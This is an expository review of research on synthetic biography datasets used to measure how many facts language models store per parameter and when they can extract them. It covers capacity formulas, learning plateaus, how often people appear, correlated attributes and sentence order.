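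Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, compared generated biographies with human ones. The human texts are 27,752 professional biographies from the Bias in Bios collection, in equal numbers from 28 professions and averaging 78 tokens. They generated the other texts with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model that they had first trained on these biographies. In one method, the model continued a real biography from its first 5 to 50 tokens. In the other, it generated a new one from a prompt with three real examples from the same profession.

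Proskurina and colleagues measured the variety of vocabulary with MTLD, a score that depends on how quickly a text starts to repeat its words. The continued biographies scored well below the human ones at low temperatures, close to them at 0.9, and above them at 1.2. To compare meaning, they used an embedding model to turn the texts into points in a space and measured how far the generated set would have to move to match the human set. The generated texts were closest to the human ones at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9, and clearly further away at 1.2. Biographies written from three examples had about as much lexical variety as the human texts but were further from them in meaning.

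A corpus can therefore match human prose in vocabulary but differ somewhat in subject matter. The figures may not carry over to bioR, where a model 60 times larger had six facts to express. MTLD also measures repetition within running text. For augmentation, it would be more useful to know how much two biographies of the same person differ, which neither measure shows.

Proskurina and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether training on such texts strengthens the link between gender and occupation. For each profession, they compared how often a model recognized it from men's biographies and from women's, then averaged the squared difference across professions. The score was 13.2 after training on human biographies, and between 15.8 and 17.5 in all four set-ups after one round of training on generated ones. Results were less consistent in later rounds, in which the model kept learning from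 its own output. In one set-up the score reached 20.4 in the fourth round. In another it rose to 18.8 and then fell back to 13.5, while the model also got worse at recognizing professions in general.

Only the first round resembles bioR, since Allen-Zhu and Li never trained Llama on its own biographies. That round suggests that a language model's prose can associate a person's gender and job more strongly than human prose does. Lexical variety was of little use in detecting this, because in most professions it stayed within a narrow range over the rounds while the gender gap changed considerably.

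### The costs of free prose

LLMs can now generate moderately sized corpora cheaply. Selvam and Ghosh paid $280 for their whole corpus, or about 1,400 texts per dollar. At that rate, the 40 million biographies of the larger bioR would cost around $29,000, while a templated corpus costs almost nothing. Training on LLM-written text also takes more compute. In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li considered bioR the harder corpus and trained a 302-million-parameter model on it for 150,000 steps, compared with a 124-million-parameter model and 80,000 steps for bioS.

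Checking the text is the larger difficulty. Nobody can read 40 million biographies the way one person can read a few hundred templates, so researchers have to check a sample or use another model, which makes its own mistakes. If someone reads 200 random biographies and finds no altered facts, the true share with an altered fact could still be as high as 3/200, or 1.5%, at 95% confidence. In a corpus of 40 million, that would be 600,000 biographies.

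Even a biography that passes every check leaves some doubt about where it states a fact. Pratt's biography mentions her employer four times, three of them as "P&G", and never explicitly states her work city. Depending on the counting rule, one pass through the biography gives one to four exposures to her employer and zero or one to her work city.

The P-probe has the same difficulty because it depends on identifying where each value first appears. In "Vice President of P&G Global Business Services at Procter & Gamble", a program that searches for the company's full name would place the probe after "at". By then the model has processed "P&G", so a correct prediction wouldn't show that it had associated the employer with Nicole Pratt's name.

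## The number of people and how often each appears

The largest bioS corpus has 20 million people, the largest bioR has one million, and some newer LLM-written corpora have only one or two thousand. How much the number of people matters depends partly on how many facts a model can store. In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li measured this with the capacity ratio, the number of bits of factual knowledge a model stores per parameter.

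### From people to bits

For bioS they calculate the ratio as

R = [N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

N is the number of people in the corpus and P is the number of parameters in the model. N₀ is the number of full names the program could have formed, which is 160 million. S₀ is the number of different rows it could have drawn for one person:

S₀ = 2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 ≈ 212 trillion

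The factors are the two possible pronouns and the sizes of the five independent value pools.

The remaining terms are losses measured on the trained model. p₂ is its loss on all of a person's attribute values together, averaged over the people, and p₁ is its average loss on a full name. Raising e to the power of a loss gives the number of equally likely options that would produce that loss. If the model has stored nothing about individuals, all S₀ rows are equally likely, so e^p₂ is S₀ and each person counts for log₂(S₀/S₀), or zero bits. If it has stored every value, p₂ is 0, so e^p₂ is 1 and each person counts for log₂(S₀), or 47.6 bits. If it has stored everything except the birth dates, 67,200 rows are still equally likely, and each person counts for 31.6 bits.

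The loss on names, p₁, can't fall to zero because the biographies come in random order, so a model can't predict whose is next. At best, a model gives each of the N names in the corpus a probability of 1/N. Then e^p₁ equals N, and each name counts for log₂(N₀/N) bits. With 100,000 people, that is log₂(1,600), or 10.6 bits.

Each person therefore carries 58.2 bits, and 100,000 people carry about 5.8 million. At 2 bits per parameter, about 2.9 million parameters can hold them. The same calculation for other populations gives:

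| People | Bits per name | Total bits | Parameters filled at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 16.3 | 0.13 million | 0.06 million |
| 100,000 | 10.6 | 5.8 million | 2.9 million |
| 1 million | 7.3 | 55 million | 27 million |
| 10 million | 4.0 | 516 million | 258 million |
| 20 million | 3.0 | 1,012 million | 506 million |

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, apart from small terms, a model's parameters must contain at least as many bits as the top line of the formula gives. This holds however the model stores the facts, but it assumes that storing the lists of possible values, such as the 300 university names, takes no bits.

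The smallest GPT-2, counted as having 88 million parameters, could hold 176 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. The facts about the 100,000 people in the 2023 experiments take up about 3% of that, so it would take roughly 3.3 million people to fill the model.

The number of people alone can mislead, because the bits per person depend on the lists of possible attribute values. *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage* (2026), a study of models that can run for a varying number of steps, also uses six attributes per person, but it splits the birthday into a day and a month, with no year. Each person has only 33.39 bits of attribute values. The scoring is also stricter, because an attribute adds to the total only if the model gives the exact answer in at least four of five test templates, whereas the formula above gives partial credit for narrowing down the options.

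### Two bits at 1,000 exposures, one bit at 100

To find the most a model can store, Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2 models with 1 million to 0.5 billion parameters on populations of different sizes. They first used populations of 10,000 to 10 million people, with 1,000 exposures to every fact. Peak storage was at least 2 bits per parameter, whatever the model's depth or width, and no model exceeded 2.3. When the facts required 1.8 bits per parameter or less, the models learned nearly all of them, so 3.2 million parameters are enough for 100,000 people.

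The experiments with 2 million or more people used only one model size per population, chosen so that the whole corpus contained about 2 bits of information per parameter. Training on 10 million people took 8.5 days on 64 A100 processors, so limiting the number of runs was understandable. But because a model can't store more facts than the corpus contains, these runs could not have shown a ratio much above 2. They confirm that large models reach 2 bits per parameter, but the evidence that models stop there comes from the smaller populations.

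With 100 exposures per fact, the peak ratio falls to about 1. These runs use between 50,000 and 20 million people. Allen-Zhu and Li left out populations of 10,000 and 20,000 because training would have been too short. They estimate that a language model needs at least 50,000 training steps, regardless of batch size. Ten thousand people with 100 biographies each give about 73 million tokens, enough for only 12,000 steps even at the smallest batch size they used.

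Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the second result applies to rare knowledge, so that a model stores facts appearing only 100 times at 1 bit per parameter. But every fact in these runs was equally rare. In ordinary text, rare facts compete with common ones, and when Allen-Zhu and Li added other material to the training text, the number of bits stored per parameter sometimes fell much further.

The formula uses the model's loss on biographical sentences, so it doesn't measure whether the model can answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li also ran the extraction test, and the models could answer questions about most of what they had stored from bioS. Accuracy fell only in models at the limit of their capacity, by a factor of 1.2. The ability to answer depends on the resampled text, since models trained on one fixed biography per person also store close to 2 bits per parameter but can answer almost no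 questions.

Models have also reached 2 bits per parameter on data other than bioS. On bioD, the corpus of random ID strings, the peak ratio stayed at or above 2 as the number of attributes went from 1 to 50. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) measured capacity on triples of subject, relation and object, without sentences around them. They searched for the smallest one-layer model that could learn each set of triples perfectly within 40,000 exposures. For sets of 1,560 to 49,920 facts, these models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to the 2024 figure. Smaller sets gave 0.72 to 1.80.

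Basareh and colleagues dispute that the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its size. In their experiments, the width a model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But their conclusion doesn't count the embedding table, which holds one row of parameters for every token. They gave each subject its own token, so more facts meant a longer table, and for the largest set the table contained 99% of all parameters. In bioS, names are combinations of existing tokens, so a new person adds no parameters and the logarithmic rule may not hold. They name bioS as a next step.

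*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) gives a higher figure, 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter, for models that memorize random sequences of tokens. Every token in a random sequence counts towards the total, while a model trained on bioS must also learn sentences that don't count, and must recall the right value when the name and the attribute appear in a new context. These differences probably contribute to the gap, though nobody has measured both figures on the same models.

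Based on their result of 2 bits per parameter, Allen-Zhu and Li predicted that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than their estimate for English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Such a model is 14 times the size of the largest in their main results, and the prediction assumes that it is exposed to every fact about 1,000 times.

### Full models and nearly empty ones

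Researchers can compare the capacity of two models only if the training data contains more facts than either can store. Suppose two architectures with 88 million parameters each learn everything about 100,000 people. Both store 5.8 million bits, or 0.07 bits per parameter, so the experiment can't show which could have held more. Researchers have to add people or shrink the models until they no longer learn every fact.

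In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with 1,000 exposures, LLaMA and Mistral models stored about as much as GPT-2, and so did a GPT-2 without its MLP layers, the blocks that process each token separately. With 100 exposures, LLaMA and Mistral stored up to 1.3 times less than GPT-2, and removing GPT-2's MLP layers reduced the amount stored by a factor of more than 1.5. Allen-Zhu and Li traced LLaMA's deficit to its gated MLP layers, a variant that takes longer to train. Since the differences disappear with enough exposures, they reflect how fast the models learn.

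They also needed full models to test how rounding the parameters after training affected stored knowledge. Rounding to 8 bits removed almost none of it, even in models that stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, while rounding to 4 bits removed more than half.

Later comparisons of architectures have kept this design. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) applies the same ratio to models that run their layers repeatedly. A December 2025 part of Allen-Zhu and Li's series uses 100 exposures, where architectures are easier to tell apart. It varies both the number of people and the model size to find the peak.

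Lack of capacity can't explain the failure to extract facts, because it appeared in models with far more parameters than they needed to store those facts. In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with 682 million parameters on one fixed biography for each of 100,000 people. That is nearly 7,000 parameters per person, while each person's name and facts need only about 30. After seeing each biography 1,350 times, the model had memorized them but still failed to extract the facts.

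Allen-Zhu and Li say that models' failure to extract facts from fixed biographies isn't limited to small populations. In two footnotes to their 2023 paper, they report similar results with 20 million people and models of up to 1 billion parameters. If they are right, the failure persists when the facts take up about half of the model's capacity instead of half a percent. However, the footnotes give no accuracies, and the 2024 paper cites the 2023 experiments when it mentions the failure. The claim is plausible because the explanation doesn't depend on the number of people, but the published evidence is much stronger for 100,000 people.

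### The delay before individual facts

The number of people also affects how long a model trains before it learns anything about them. Zucchet and colleagues tracked this by testing their model on unseen templates. The model first quickly learns how common each value is. Its loss then stays at H, the loss of an ideal model that knows nothing about individuals, sometimes for thousands of steps. The model begins to connect people with their attributes only after this plateau.

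In a model with 44 million parameters, the length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which ranged from 4,000 to 256,000. The model therefore needs roughly the same number of exposures to each person before the plateau ends, regardless of population size. That fits a statistical explanation, in which the model needs several biographies of the same person to detect that the values belong to that person. Limited capacity isn't the cause here either, since 256,000 people carry about 18 million bits, or 0.4 bits per parameter.

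During the plateau, the model learns to attend to the person's name, which it must do to predict an employer. Earlier in training, it attends mostly to the words that indicate the type of attribute. Zucchet and colleagues tested whether the need to learn this attention pattern causes the plateau. They trained one model, saved it at several stages, and then restarted training from the same initial parameters while imposing the attention patterns of a saved version. The new model had no plateau when given patterns from after the original plateau, but patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps made it learn more slowly than patterns from an untrained model did. Because the experiment changed attention directly, it gives stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would.

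The plateau also appears in larger models, with up to 400 million parameters, and in a recurrent model. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) also reports a plateau, regardless of how many rewordings each person's biography has.

The delay can make comparisons between populations of different sizes misleading. Zucchet and colleagues normally train for 16,000 steps of 128 biographies, about 2 million in total. Each person then appears 32 times in a population of 64,000, but only 8 times in a population of 256,000. If accuracy is lower for the larger population, the cause may be fewer exposures per person rather than the number of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li avoid this problem in their capacity experiments by training longer when there are more people.

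Filling a model to capacity takes the 1,000 exposures used in the 2024 experiments, but a model with spare capacity needs far fewer to learn most individual facts. In one of Zucchet and colleagues' runs, a model trained on 83,000 people reached 97.7% accuracy after about 25 exposures to each person. Its facts came to only about 0.14 bits per parameter.

### When some people appear more often

In all the experiments so far, everyone appears equally often. Real people don't, so Zucchet and colleagues also drew people with unequal probabilities. They ranked the population and gave the person at rank i a probability proportional to

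i^(−α)

With α = 0, everyone is equally likely to appear. With α = 1, the second person appears half as often as the first, the third one-third as often, and so on.

The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the population size. The model learns to attend to names from the few people who appear very often, and can then do the same for everyone else. But unequal frequencies leave fewer biographies for the rare people. With 64,000 people, 2 million biographies and α = 0.7, the most common person appears about 23,000 times and the rarest about 10 times, compared with 32 times each under equal frequencies. After the plateau, the rare people lower the average, and equal frequencies work best.

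Which effect is larger depends on the length of training. If there are so many people or so few steps that the plateau would take up most of the run, a more unequal distribution leaves the model with more knowledge at the end. Zucchet and colleagues also tried to get both benefits by training on a subset of people first and on everyone afterwards. With 128,000 people, this reached 94.9% accuracy. To check that the gain didn't come just from concentrating on fewer people, they compared it with a model trained on only 83,000. That model reached 97.7% accuracy, which would amount to only 63.3% across all 128,000 people.

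In another of their runs, 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as the other 120,000 people. By the end, each celebrity had appeared about 89 times and each of the others about 11 times. The model was reliably right about the celebrities, but its accuracy on everyone else was about 50%.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, controlled the frequencies more directly. They divided people into nine equal groups and, within a single training run, showed the model each person 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times, depending on the group. When they inserted biographies of 20,000 people into ordinary web text, the model rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer. Most of the rise in recall came between about 10 and 100 exposures. They prompted the model with the beginning of a training template, which tests memorization, and extraction could well require more exposures.

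Their design also shows how an average can hide how little a model learns about people who rarely appear. The four rarest groups contain 44% of the people but only 3% of the biographies. If the test texts have the same proportions as the training text, a model could have learned nothing about nearly half the people with little effect on its average loss. Lu and Zhang found a milder case of this problem when they compared ordinary 16-bit training with a 4-bit format that saves computation. In web text, the 4-bit model's loss was only about 2% higher, but it needed 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall.

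The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter updates, may also affect how well a model learns rare facts. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) tests this with questions about invented people whose frequencies follow a power law, and scores common and rare groups separately.

### What a small population can support

LLM-written corpora are smaller mainly because each added person means more text to generate and check. At 2 bits per parameter, the facts about the million people in the largest version of bioR are enough to fill a model of 27 million parameters, so the ratio near 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li also found on bioR comes from models of about that size or smaller. The templated corpus extends the same measurement to models with half a billion parameters.

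The newer LLM-written corpora describe between 1,000 and 10,000 people. They are used to study unlearning, contradictions and the leaking of personal details, none of which requires a model that has stored as many facts as it can hold.

A few thousand people are enough to compare how quickly models learn. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) trains a model with 35 million parameters on 8,192 people, or 49,152 facts, using three optimizers. All three reach similar accuracy after 30,000 steps, but with Muon the model learns to tell people apart sooner. The similar final accuracies don't measure capacity, because the facts amount to roughly half a million bits and the model could hold over a hundred times as many.

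Two thousand people are enough to detect large effects of the training text on extraction. If questions about half of them are held out of training for testing, an accuracy of 50% on one attribute has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points from the choice of people. That is small enough to distinguish a model that fails most questions from one that answers most of them correctly, but it doesn't account for differences between training runs.

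*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) uses 15,000 people to test whether biographies and question-answer pairs about the same facts compete for space in a model. With so few people, capacity can be studied only in a tiny model. If the people had attributes like those in bioS, the facts about them would fill fewer than half a million parameters. Results from a model that small may not hold for one with hundreds of millions of parameters.

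Small populations also make people easier to identify. If a program draws 2,000 people from the name lists of bioS, each last name belongs to about two of them, and a first and last name almost always identify one person. With 20 million people, about 50 share each first and last name, so the model has to use the middle name as well. A model that can recall facts about 2,000 people may therefore not have learned to combine all three names.

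When a model fails on a small corpus, the cause can be hard to identify. If the corpus has 2,000 people, fine-tuning on half of them provides questions about 1,000, compared with 50,000 in the 2023 experiments, so the model may fail because it trained on too few questions. A probe for university would also have little training data, with about seven people for each of 300 possible universities, and fewer if some people are kept for testing.

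## Whether attributes are independent

The bioS program draws Anya Briar Forger's birth city and university independently, so knowing that she studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology doesn't help to predict that she was born in Princeton. Zucchet and colleagues call such facts atomic because none follows from the others. They consider this one of the design's main advantages, since a model has to recall an atomic fact rather than infer it.

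In real lives, attributes are often correlated, so a model asked what a particular surgeon studied can answer "medicine" without having stored anything about her. When attributes are independent, a model that knows nothing about individuals can only guess from how common each value is, so any better score shows knowledge of particular people.

### The loss of a model that knows nobody

To compute the attribute loss, Zucchet and colleagues add up the model's loss on all the tokens of each value in a biography, then average over the six values. If the model gives the whole value a probability of p, its loss on that value is −ln p. A model that spreads its probability equally over 800 cities has a loss of ln 800, or about 6.7, on the right one, whether the city's name is one token or four. Averaging over tokens would make the result depend on the tokenizer.

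The no-knowledge baseline is the attribute loss of the ideal model that knows only how common each value is. With equally common values, its loss on an attribute is the natural logarithm of their number, measured in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits:

| Attribute | Possible values | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 74,400 | 11.2 |
| Birthplace | 800 | 6.7 |
| Current location | 800 | 6.7 |
| Company | 500 | 6.2 |
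| University | 200 | 5.3 |
| Major | 100 | 4.6 |
| Average | | 6.8 |

An attribute loss below 6.8 nats doesn't show which facts the model has learned. The loss would be 4.9 if the model had learned only everyone's birth date, and 6.0 if it had learned only their majors.

Zucchet and colleagues also report attribute accuracy, which counts a value as right only if the model predicts every token correctly. Guessing would succeed about 0.3% of the time, averaged over the six attributes.

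### The work city

Work city is the exception to independence in bioS, because the employer's headquarters determines it. Of the 263 employers, 36 are based in New York, so a model that always answers "New York, NY" gets 13.7% of the work cities right. A model that always names the same employer gets 0.4% of the employers right.

Allen-Zhu and Li report that the work city shows the weakest extraction of the six attributes. The scores need to be read against guessing:

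| Corpus | Employer, % correct | Work city, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| (constant guess) | 0.4 | 13.7 |
| single | 1.1 | 13.8 |
| single+fullname | 50.5 | 14.1 |
| multi5+fullname | 91.9 | 26.8 |
| multi5+permute+fullname | 93.7 | 99.0 |

On the basic corpus, the model seems to do better on work cities than on employers, but New York accounts for nearly all of that. On single+fullname, it can name half the employers correctly but does no better than guessing on the cities.

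This happens because the model has an easier way to predict the city than remembering it for each person. In a corpus with a fixed sentence order, "Meta Platforms" is already in the text when the model has to predict "Menlo Park". The model can reduce its loss on the city to almost zero by learning where 263 companies have their headquarters, each company employing about 380 of the people. After that, little error is left to make training connect Menlo Park with Anya's name. The test question contains her name but not her employer, so the model can't directly apply what it learned about headquarters.

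This failure requires both the dependency and the fixed order. In multi5+fullname the order is fixed for every attribute, yet the model answers 88.4% of the questions about universities and 96.1% of those about majors. In multi5+permute+fullname the employer still determines the city, but the city comes first in half the biographies, so the model has to predict it without having seen the employer. In that version, the model even answers questions about the work city more accurately than those about the employer. One likely reason is that a model that confuses two New York companies still gets the city right. The claim that models extract the work city worst therefore holds for the fixed-order versions but not for the well-shuffled ones.

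The P-probe results are consistent with this account. For a model trained on multi5+fullname, the probe identified the employer's first token from the activations just before the birth date 98.1% of the time, but the work city's first token only 58.8% of the time. The figure for the city rose to 72.0% just before the employer and to 99.9% once the employer had appeared.

Anya's work city, Menlo Park, follows from her employer, Meta. In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether models can use this kind of link by asking for both facts in one question. Models trained on multi5+fullname answered almost perfectly when they had to give the company first, but accuracy fell drastically when they had to give the city first. They could infer the city from the employer after writing the employer's name, but mostly couldn't before. Allen-Zhu and Li report the same pattern for models 5.5 times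 larger trained on 50 times as many people. The models answered without writing out intermediate steps, so the result may not apply to a model that first writes down the employer.

A model can also rely on the easiest clue within a single value. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a BERT-style model, which learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. It did well on questions about birth dates and majors and poorly on the rest. The month, day and year of a birth date are independent, and many majors are single words, so the rest of the value offers little help in predicting a hidden word. But in "Bellevue, WA", the visible word "Bellevue" is enough to predict a hidden "WA", so the model can fill in the state without connecting it to the person's name.

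If Zucchet and colleagues had kept the link between employer and city, they would have had to calculate their no-knowledge baseline differently. Suppose each of their 500 companies had its headquarters in a different city, where all its employees lived. Treating company and location as independent would put the baseline at 6.7 nats. A model that had learned where each company was based, but nothing about any individual, would need to guess only one of the two attributes and could get below that baseline, to 5.7 nats.

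### Half the people born where they studied

Most connections between facts in real lives are looser than the one between an employer and its headquarters. Suppose that half of all people in a fact table are born in the city of their university, and that the program draws a birth city for the other half uniformly from 200 cities. If the universities are spread evenly over these cities, all 200 are equally common as birth cities, and someone looking only at that column would count log₂(200), or 7.6 bits per person.

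Given the university, however, much less remains to be learned. The university's city has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5/200 = 0.5025, and each of the 199 others has a probability of 0.5/200 = 0.0025. The entropy is

0.5025 × log₂(1/0.5025) + 199 × 0.0025 × log₂(1/0.0025) ≈ 0.5 + 4.3 = 4.8 bits

The difference of 2.8 bits is the information that the university gives about the birth city. The reduction is the same in either order, so if the biography gives the birth city first, the university takes 2.8 fewer bits to predict.

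The capacity formula for bioS assumes independent draws, so it would count 2.8 bits per person for a model that has learned only this regularity and nothing about any individual. That comes to 284,000 bits for 100,000 people and 57 million bits for 20 million people, although the rule can be stated in one sentence. For a model that has learned every fact, the formula would count 47.6 bits of attributes per person when the table contains 44.8, a proportionally smaller overstatement of 6%.

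The question test would also be misleading. A model that has stored where people studied could answer every birth-city question with the university's city and be right half the time. A researcher who compared that 50% with the 0.5% expected from random guessing would wrongly conclude that the model had stored tens of thousands of birth cities.

Allen-Zhu and Li avoid this mistake with the work city by leaving it out of their count of 47.6 bits. Counting it as an independent attribute would add as much as 7.3 bits per person, or 15%, even though a model can infer the city from the employer once it has learned where each company has its headquarters.

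Researchers who wrote the table themselves can correct the count by using the entropy of the whole row instead of the separate entropies. Ordinary text has no such table, so *How much do language models memorize?* divides what a model holds about a text into information about the process that produced the data, which it calls generalization, and information about the specific dataset, which it calls unintended memorization. In the example, the tendency to be born near one's university counts as generalization, and the birth cities of particular people count as unintended memorization. For experiments on ordinary text, the paper uses a large reference model trained on the full data distribution to approximate the process. The accuracy of the division therefore depends on the reference model, whereas the entropy of an invented table can be calculated exactly.

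### Clues in LLM-written text

The text of a biography can introduce dependencies even when the attributes in the fact table are independent. In Johnathan Charles Wade's bioR biography, for example, the words "insurance agent" come before "Allstate" and create a dependency that the table doesn't have.

If ten of the 263 employers were insurers, a model that had learned to predict an insurer after "insurance agent" would need log₂(10), or 3.3 bits, to identify Allstate, compared with 8.0 bits without the job title. A count based on its loss on the employer's name would treat the 4.7-bit difference as knowledge about Wade. The model already incurred the loss for this information earlier in the sentence, when it predicted "insurance agent" without information about Wade's job. But the count leaves out that loss because the job title isn't one of the six attributes.

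Pronouns cause a smaller error of the same kind. The count includes one bit for each person's pronoun, but Llama seems to choose pronouns by first name. A model trained on bioR can therefore learn once that Nicole is usually "she" and store much less than one bit for the pronoun of each person named Nicole.

Such clues affect scores computed on the biographies themselves, but they can't help a model in the question test or the Q-probe, which give it only the person's name. They might lower scores there if the model learns to predict employers from job titles, as it learned to predict work cities from employers. That would depend on how often the title comes before the employer and how closely the title identifies the employer. A test sentence from a neutral template, with only the name and the type of attribute before the value, would also exclude the clues.

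### Corpora with related facts

Some researchers need connected facts. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, studied questions that take several steps, such as who is the best friend of the person mentoring the employee of someone's sibling. BioS can't support such questions because nothing in Anya's row refers to another person. Cheng and colleagues therefore used 39 relations to connect invented people and their details. To mimic the complexity of the real world, they included eight symmetric relations, such as spouse and sibling, and eight inverse pairs, such as parent and child. GPT-4o and a fake-data generator supplied the facts, and each relation has three sentence templates.

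They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine facts in new ways, so they didn't need to measure how many bits it stored. Using such a corpus to measure storage would require deciding what counts as one fact. If Ben's biography names Amina as his spouse, Amina's names Ben, and the two statements carry the same information. Suppose the corpus gives every symmetric and inverse relation from both sides, and all relations carry equally many bits. The eight symmetric relations then count as four independent ones, the sixteen inverse relations count as eight, and the remaining fifteen count in full. The total is 27, so counting all 39 relations as independent would overstate the information by 44%.

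A language model may nonetheless have to learn the two sides of a relation separately. Allen-Zhu and Li gave their models all six of a person's attributes and asked for only the first name. Accuracy was near zero, even after mixed training and on well-augmented corpora, as long as the biographies put the name before the attributes. If that carries over to family relations, a model that has learned who Ben's child is can't use this to name the child's parent. The figure of 27 would then describe the information in the corpus, and 39 would be closer to what the model has to learn. Cheng and colleagues started from pretrained models, whose training data often uses the words "parent" and "child" together, so those models might make this inference better than a model trained only on biographies.

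Inverse pairs can also make a supposedly new fact follow from a stored one, such as a fact about a parent from one about a child. Cheng and colleagues randomly divided the relations into those the model had to recall and those it could read in the prompt. Unless they kept pairs together, this would almost certainly have separated at least one of the eight.

*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) looks more directly at whether learning derivable facts makes a model less accurate on other facts. It trains small models from random parameters on sequences of three symbols, representing two things and the relation between them. The training data contain atomic facts and composite facts that follow from them by rules, much as a person's work city follows from their employer and the location of its headquarters. The experiment compares 16, 256 and 6,400 rules while holding the number of atomic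 facts constant. At a given model size, more rules led to more false statements about the atomic facts, though the effect was smaller in larger models. Adding more composite facts to the training data didn't necessarily improve accuracy on the atomic facts.

The model therefore has to learn the rules behind derivable facts, even though those facts add no information about individuals. In bioS the rules add a negligible amount to learn, since there is one for each of 263 employers in a corpus of 100,000 people. The amount could be considerable in a corpus with thousands of rules. The size of the effect in biographies is uncertain, however, because the three-symbol sequences contain no sentences or personal names.

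### Clean tables and lifelike ones

Making attributes independent is artificial, but it is justified for measuring capacity. The count of 47.6 bits per person is exact because none of the attributes in it predicts another. Independence is also justified for testing whether a model recalls a fact at all, because if attributes were correlated, the model might have worked out any correct answer from something else.

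The result is hard to apply to real knowledge because facts about real people are partly predictable from one another. On average, each new fact therefore adds fewer bits than its list of possible values suggests, and a model with a fixed capacity could hold more facts if it used the connections between them. The work-city experiments are some reason to doubt that it would, because the model in them used a connection to predict the text but then couldn't answer the question. Estimating how many real facts fit into a model requires evidence about both effects, which experiments with independent attributes don't provide.

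Researchers can study this and still measure exactly if they put a correlation of known strength into the table and calculate the baseline to match. In the example with universities and birth cities, the birth city carries 7.6 bits if nobody is deliberately placed in their university's city, 6.5 bits if a quarter of the people are, 4.8 bits if half are and 1.2 bits if nine-tenths are. Researchers could raise the share in steps to find the point at which a model stops connecting birth cities with names and starts relying on the university. They would look mainly at people born elsewhere, for whom the university points to the wrong city. The work city in bioS can't be used for this test because its rule has no exceptions.

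## The order of sentences

A model can learn to link attributes within a single biography even if they are independent in the fact table. For example, if Anya Briar Forger's birth date always comes before her birth city, the model can learn to predict Princeton from October 2, 1996, without using her name.

### How a model can do without the name

In basic bioS, where everyone's sentences come in the same order, the model works through Anya's biography from left to right:

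1. After "Anya Briar Forger was born on", it has to predict her birth date. Only her name and the wording of the phrase can identify her here.
2. For the birth city, it also has the date. There are 67,200 possible dates for 100,000 people, so each date belongs to about 1.5 people on average. The date alone narrows the choice almost as far as the name does.
3. For the university, it has the date and the birth city. These form 13.4 million combinations, and the chance that anyone else shares both of Anya's is below 1%. From here on, the model can recognize her biography without her name.
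4. By the time it has to predict Meta Platforms, it has four earlier values to go on, all of them closer than the name.

As with the work city, once the model can predict Meta Platforms almost perfectly from the preceding values, there is little error left to correct, so further training does little to connect the company with Anya's name.

A question about Anya's employer contains none of those values, and fine-tuning doesn't supply them. The model can memorize the answers for the people in the training questions, but those answers contain no information about anyone else. The model could presumably find Anya's employer by reciting her whole biography first, but the test requires an immediate answer.

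### One order for everyone

After training on this corpus, Allen-Zhu and Li's model answered 9.7% of the questions correctly on average. It got 33% of the birth dates right, but only 2.3% of the universities, 4.0% of the majors and 1.1% of the employers.

The P-probe results fit the explanation above. The table gives the percentage of first tokens that the probe predicted correctly, at the position just before the value and at the one just before the previous value:

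| Attribute | Constant guess | Before the previous value | Before the value itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth city | 2.5 | 5.9 | 100 |
| University | 37.0 | 37.1 | 99.2 |
| Major | 4.0 | 5.4 | 99.9 |
| Employer | 1.5 | 2.4 | 99.5 |
| Work city | 14.8 | 69.1 | 100 |

For most attributes, the probe does little better than guessing until the model is about to produce the value. The exception is the work city, which the probe can infer from the employer's name as soon as the model is about to produce that name.

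The probe also predicts every birth month correctly from the position just before the date, yet the model answers only a third of the questions about birth dates. This is probably partly because the probe predicts only the month, while a correct answer also needs the day and year. Another likely reason is that the probe reads the model after a phrase such as "was born on", which is an extra clue because each person's phrase is fixed. Allen-Zhu and Li noticed that such phrases could raise the probe's accuracy.

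### Shuffling without rewording

The permute variants differ from basic bioS only in sentence order, but extraction, in percent, changes a great deal:

| Orders | University | Major | Employer | Work city | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 2.3 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 13.8 | 9.7 |
| One random order per person | 2.4 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 13.7 | 4.4 |
| Five random orders per person | 58.3 | 64.9 | 90.5 | 97.7 | about 70 |

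One shuffle lowers the mean, although none of the four attributes in the table gets noticeably worse, so the loss must come from the other two, birth date and birth city. With a mean of 4.4%, these two can add up to only about 2%, so birth date has fallen from 33% to at most 2%. That alone lowers the mean by more than 5 points, nearly all of the drop.

The birth date loses its advantage because it no longer always follows the name. When every biography has the same sentence order, all 50,000 people in the fine-tuning questions have their birth date directly after their name, so the model can learn one way of answering that also works for the other half of the people. When each person's sentences are shuffled once, only about 8,300 of the 50,000 have their birth date there. Each person still has a single fixed text, and the model can still predict every later value from what comes before it.

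Shuffling the sentences once per person may also reduce extraction for reasons other than an attribute losing the advantage of coming first. When every sentence repeats the full name, replacing one shared order with one random order per person lowers extraction from 63.0% to 36.9% for universities and from 50.5% to 31.4% for employers, although neither attribute came first in the shared order. Allen-Zhu and Li say only that a single shuffle makes extraction harder.

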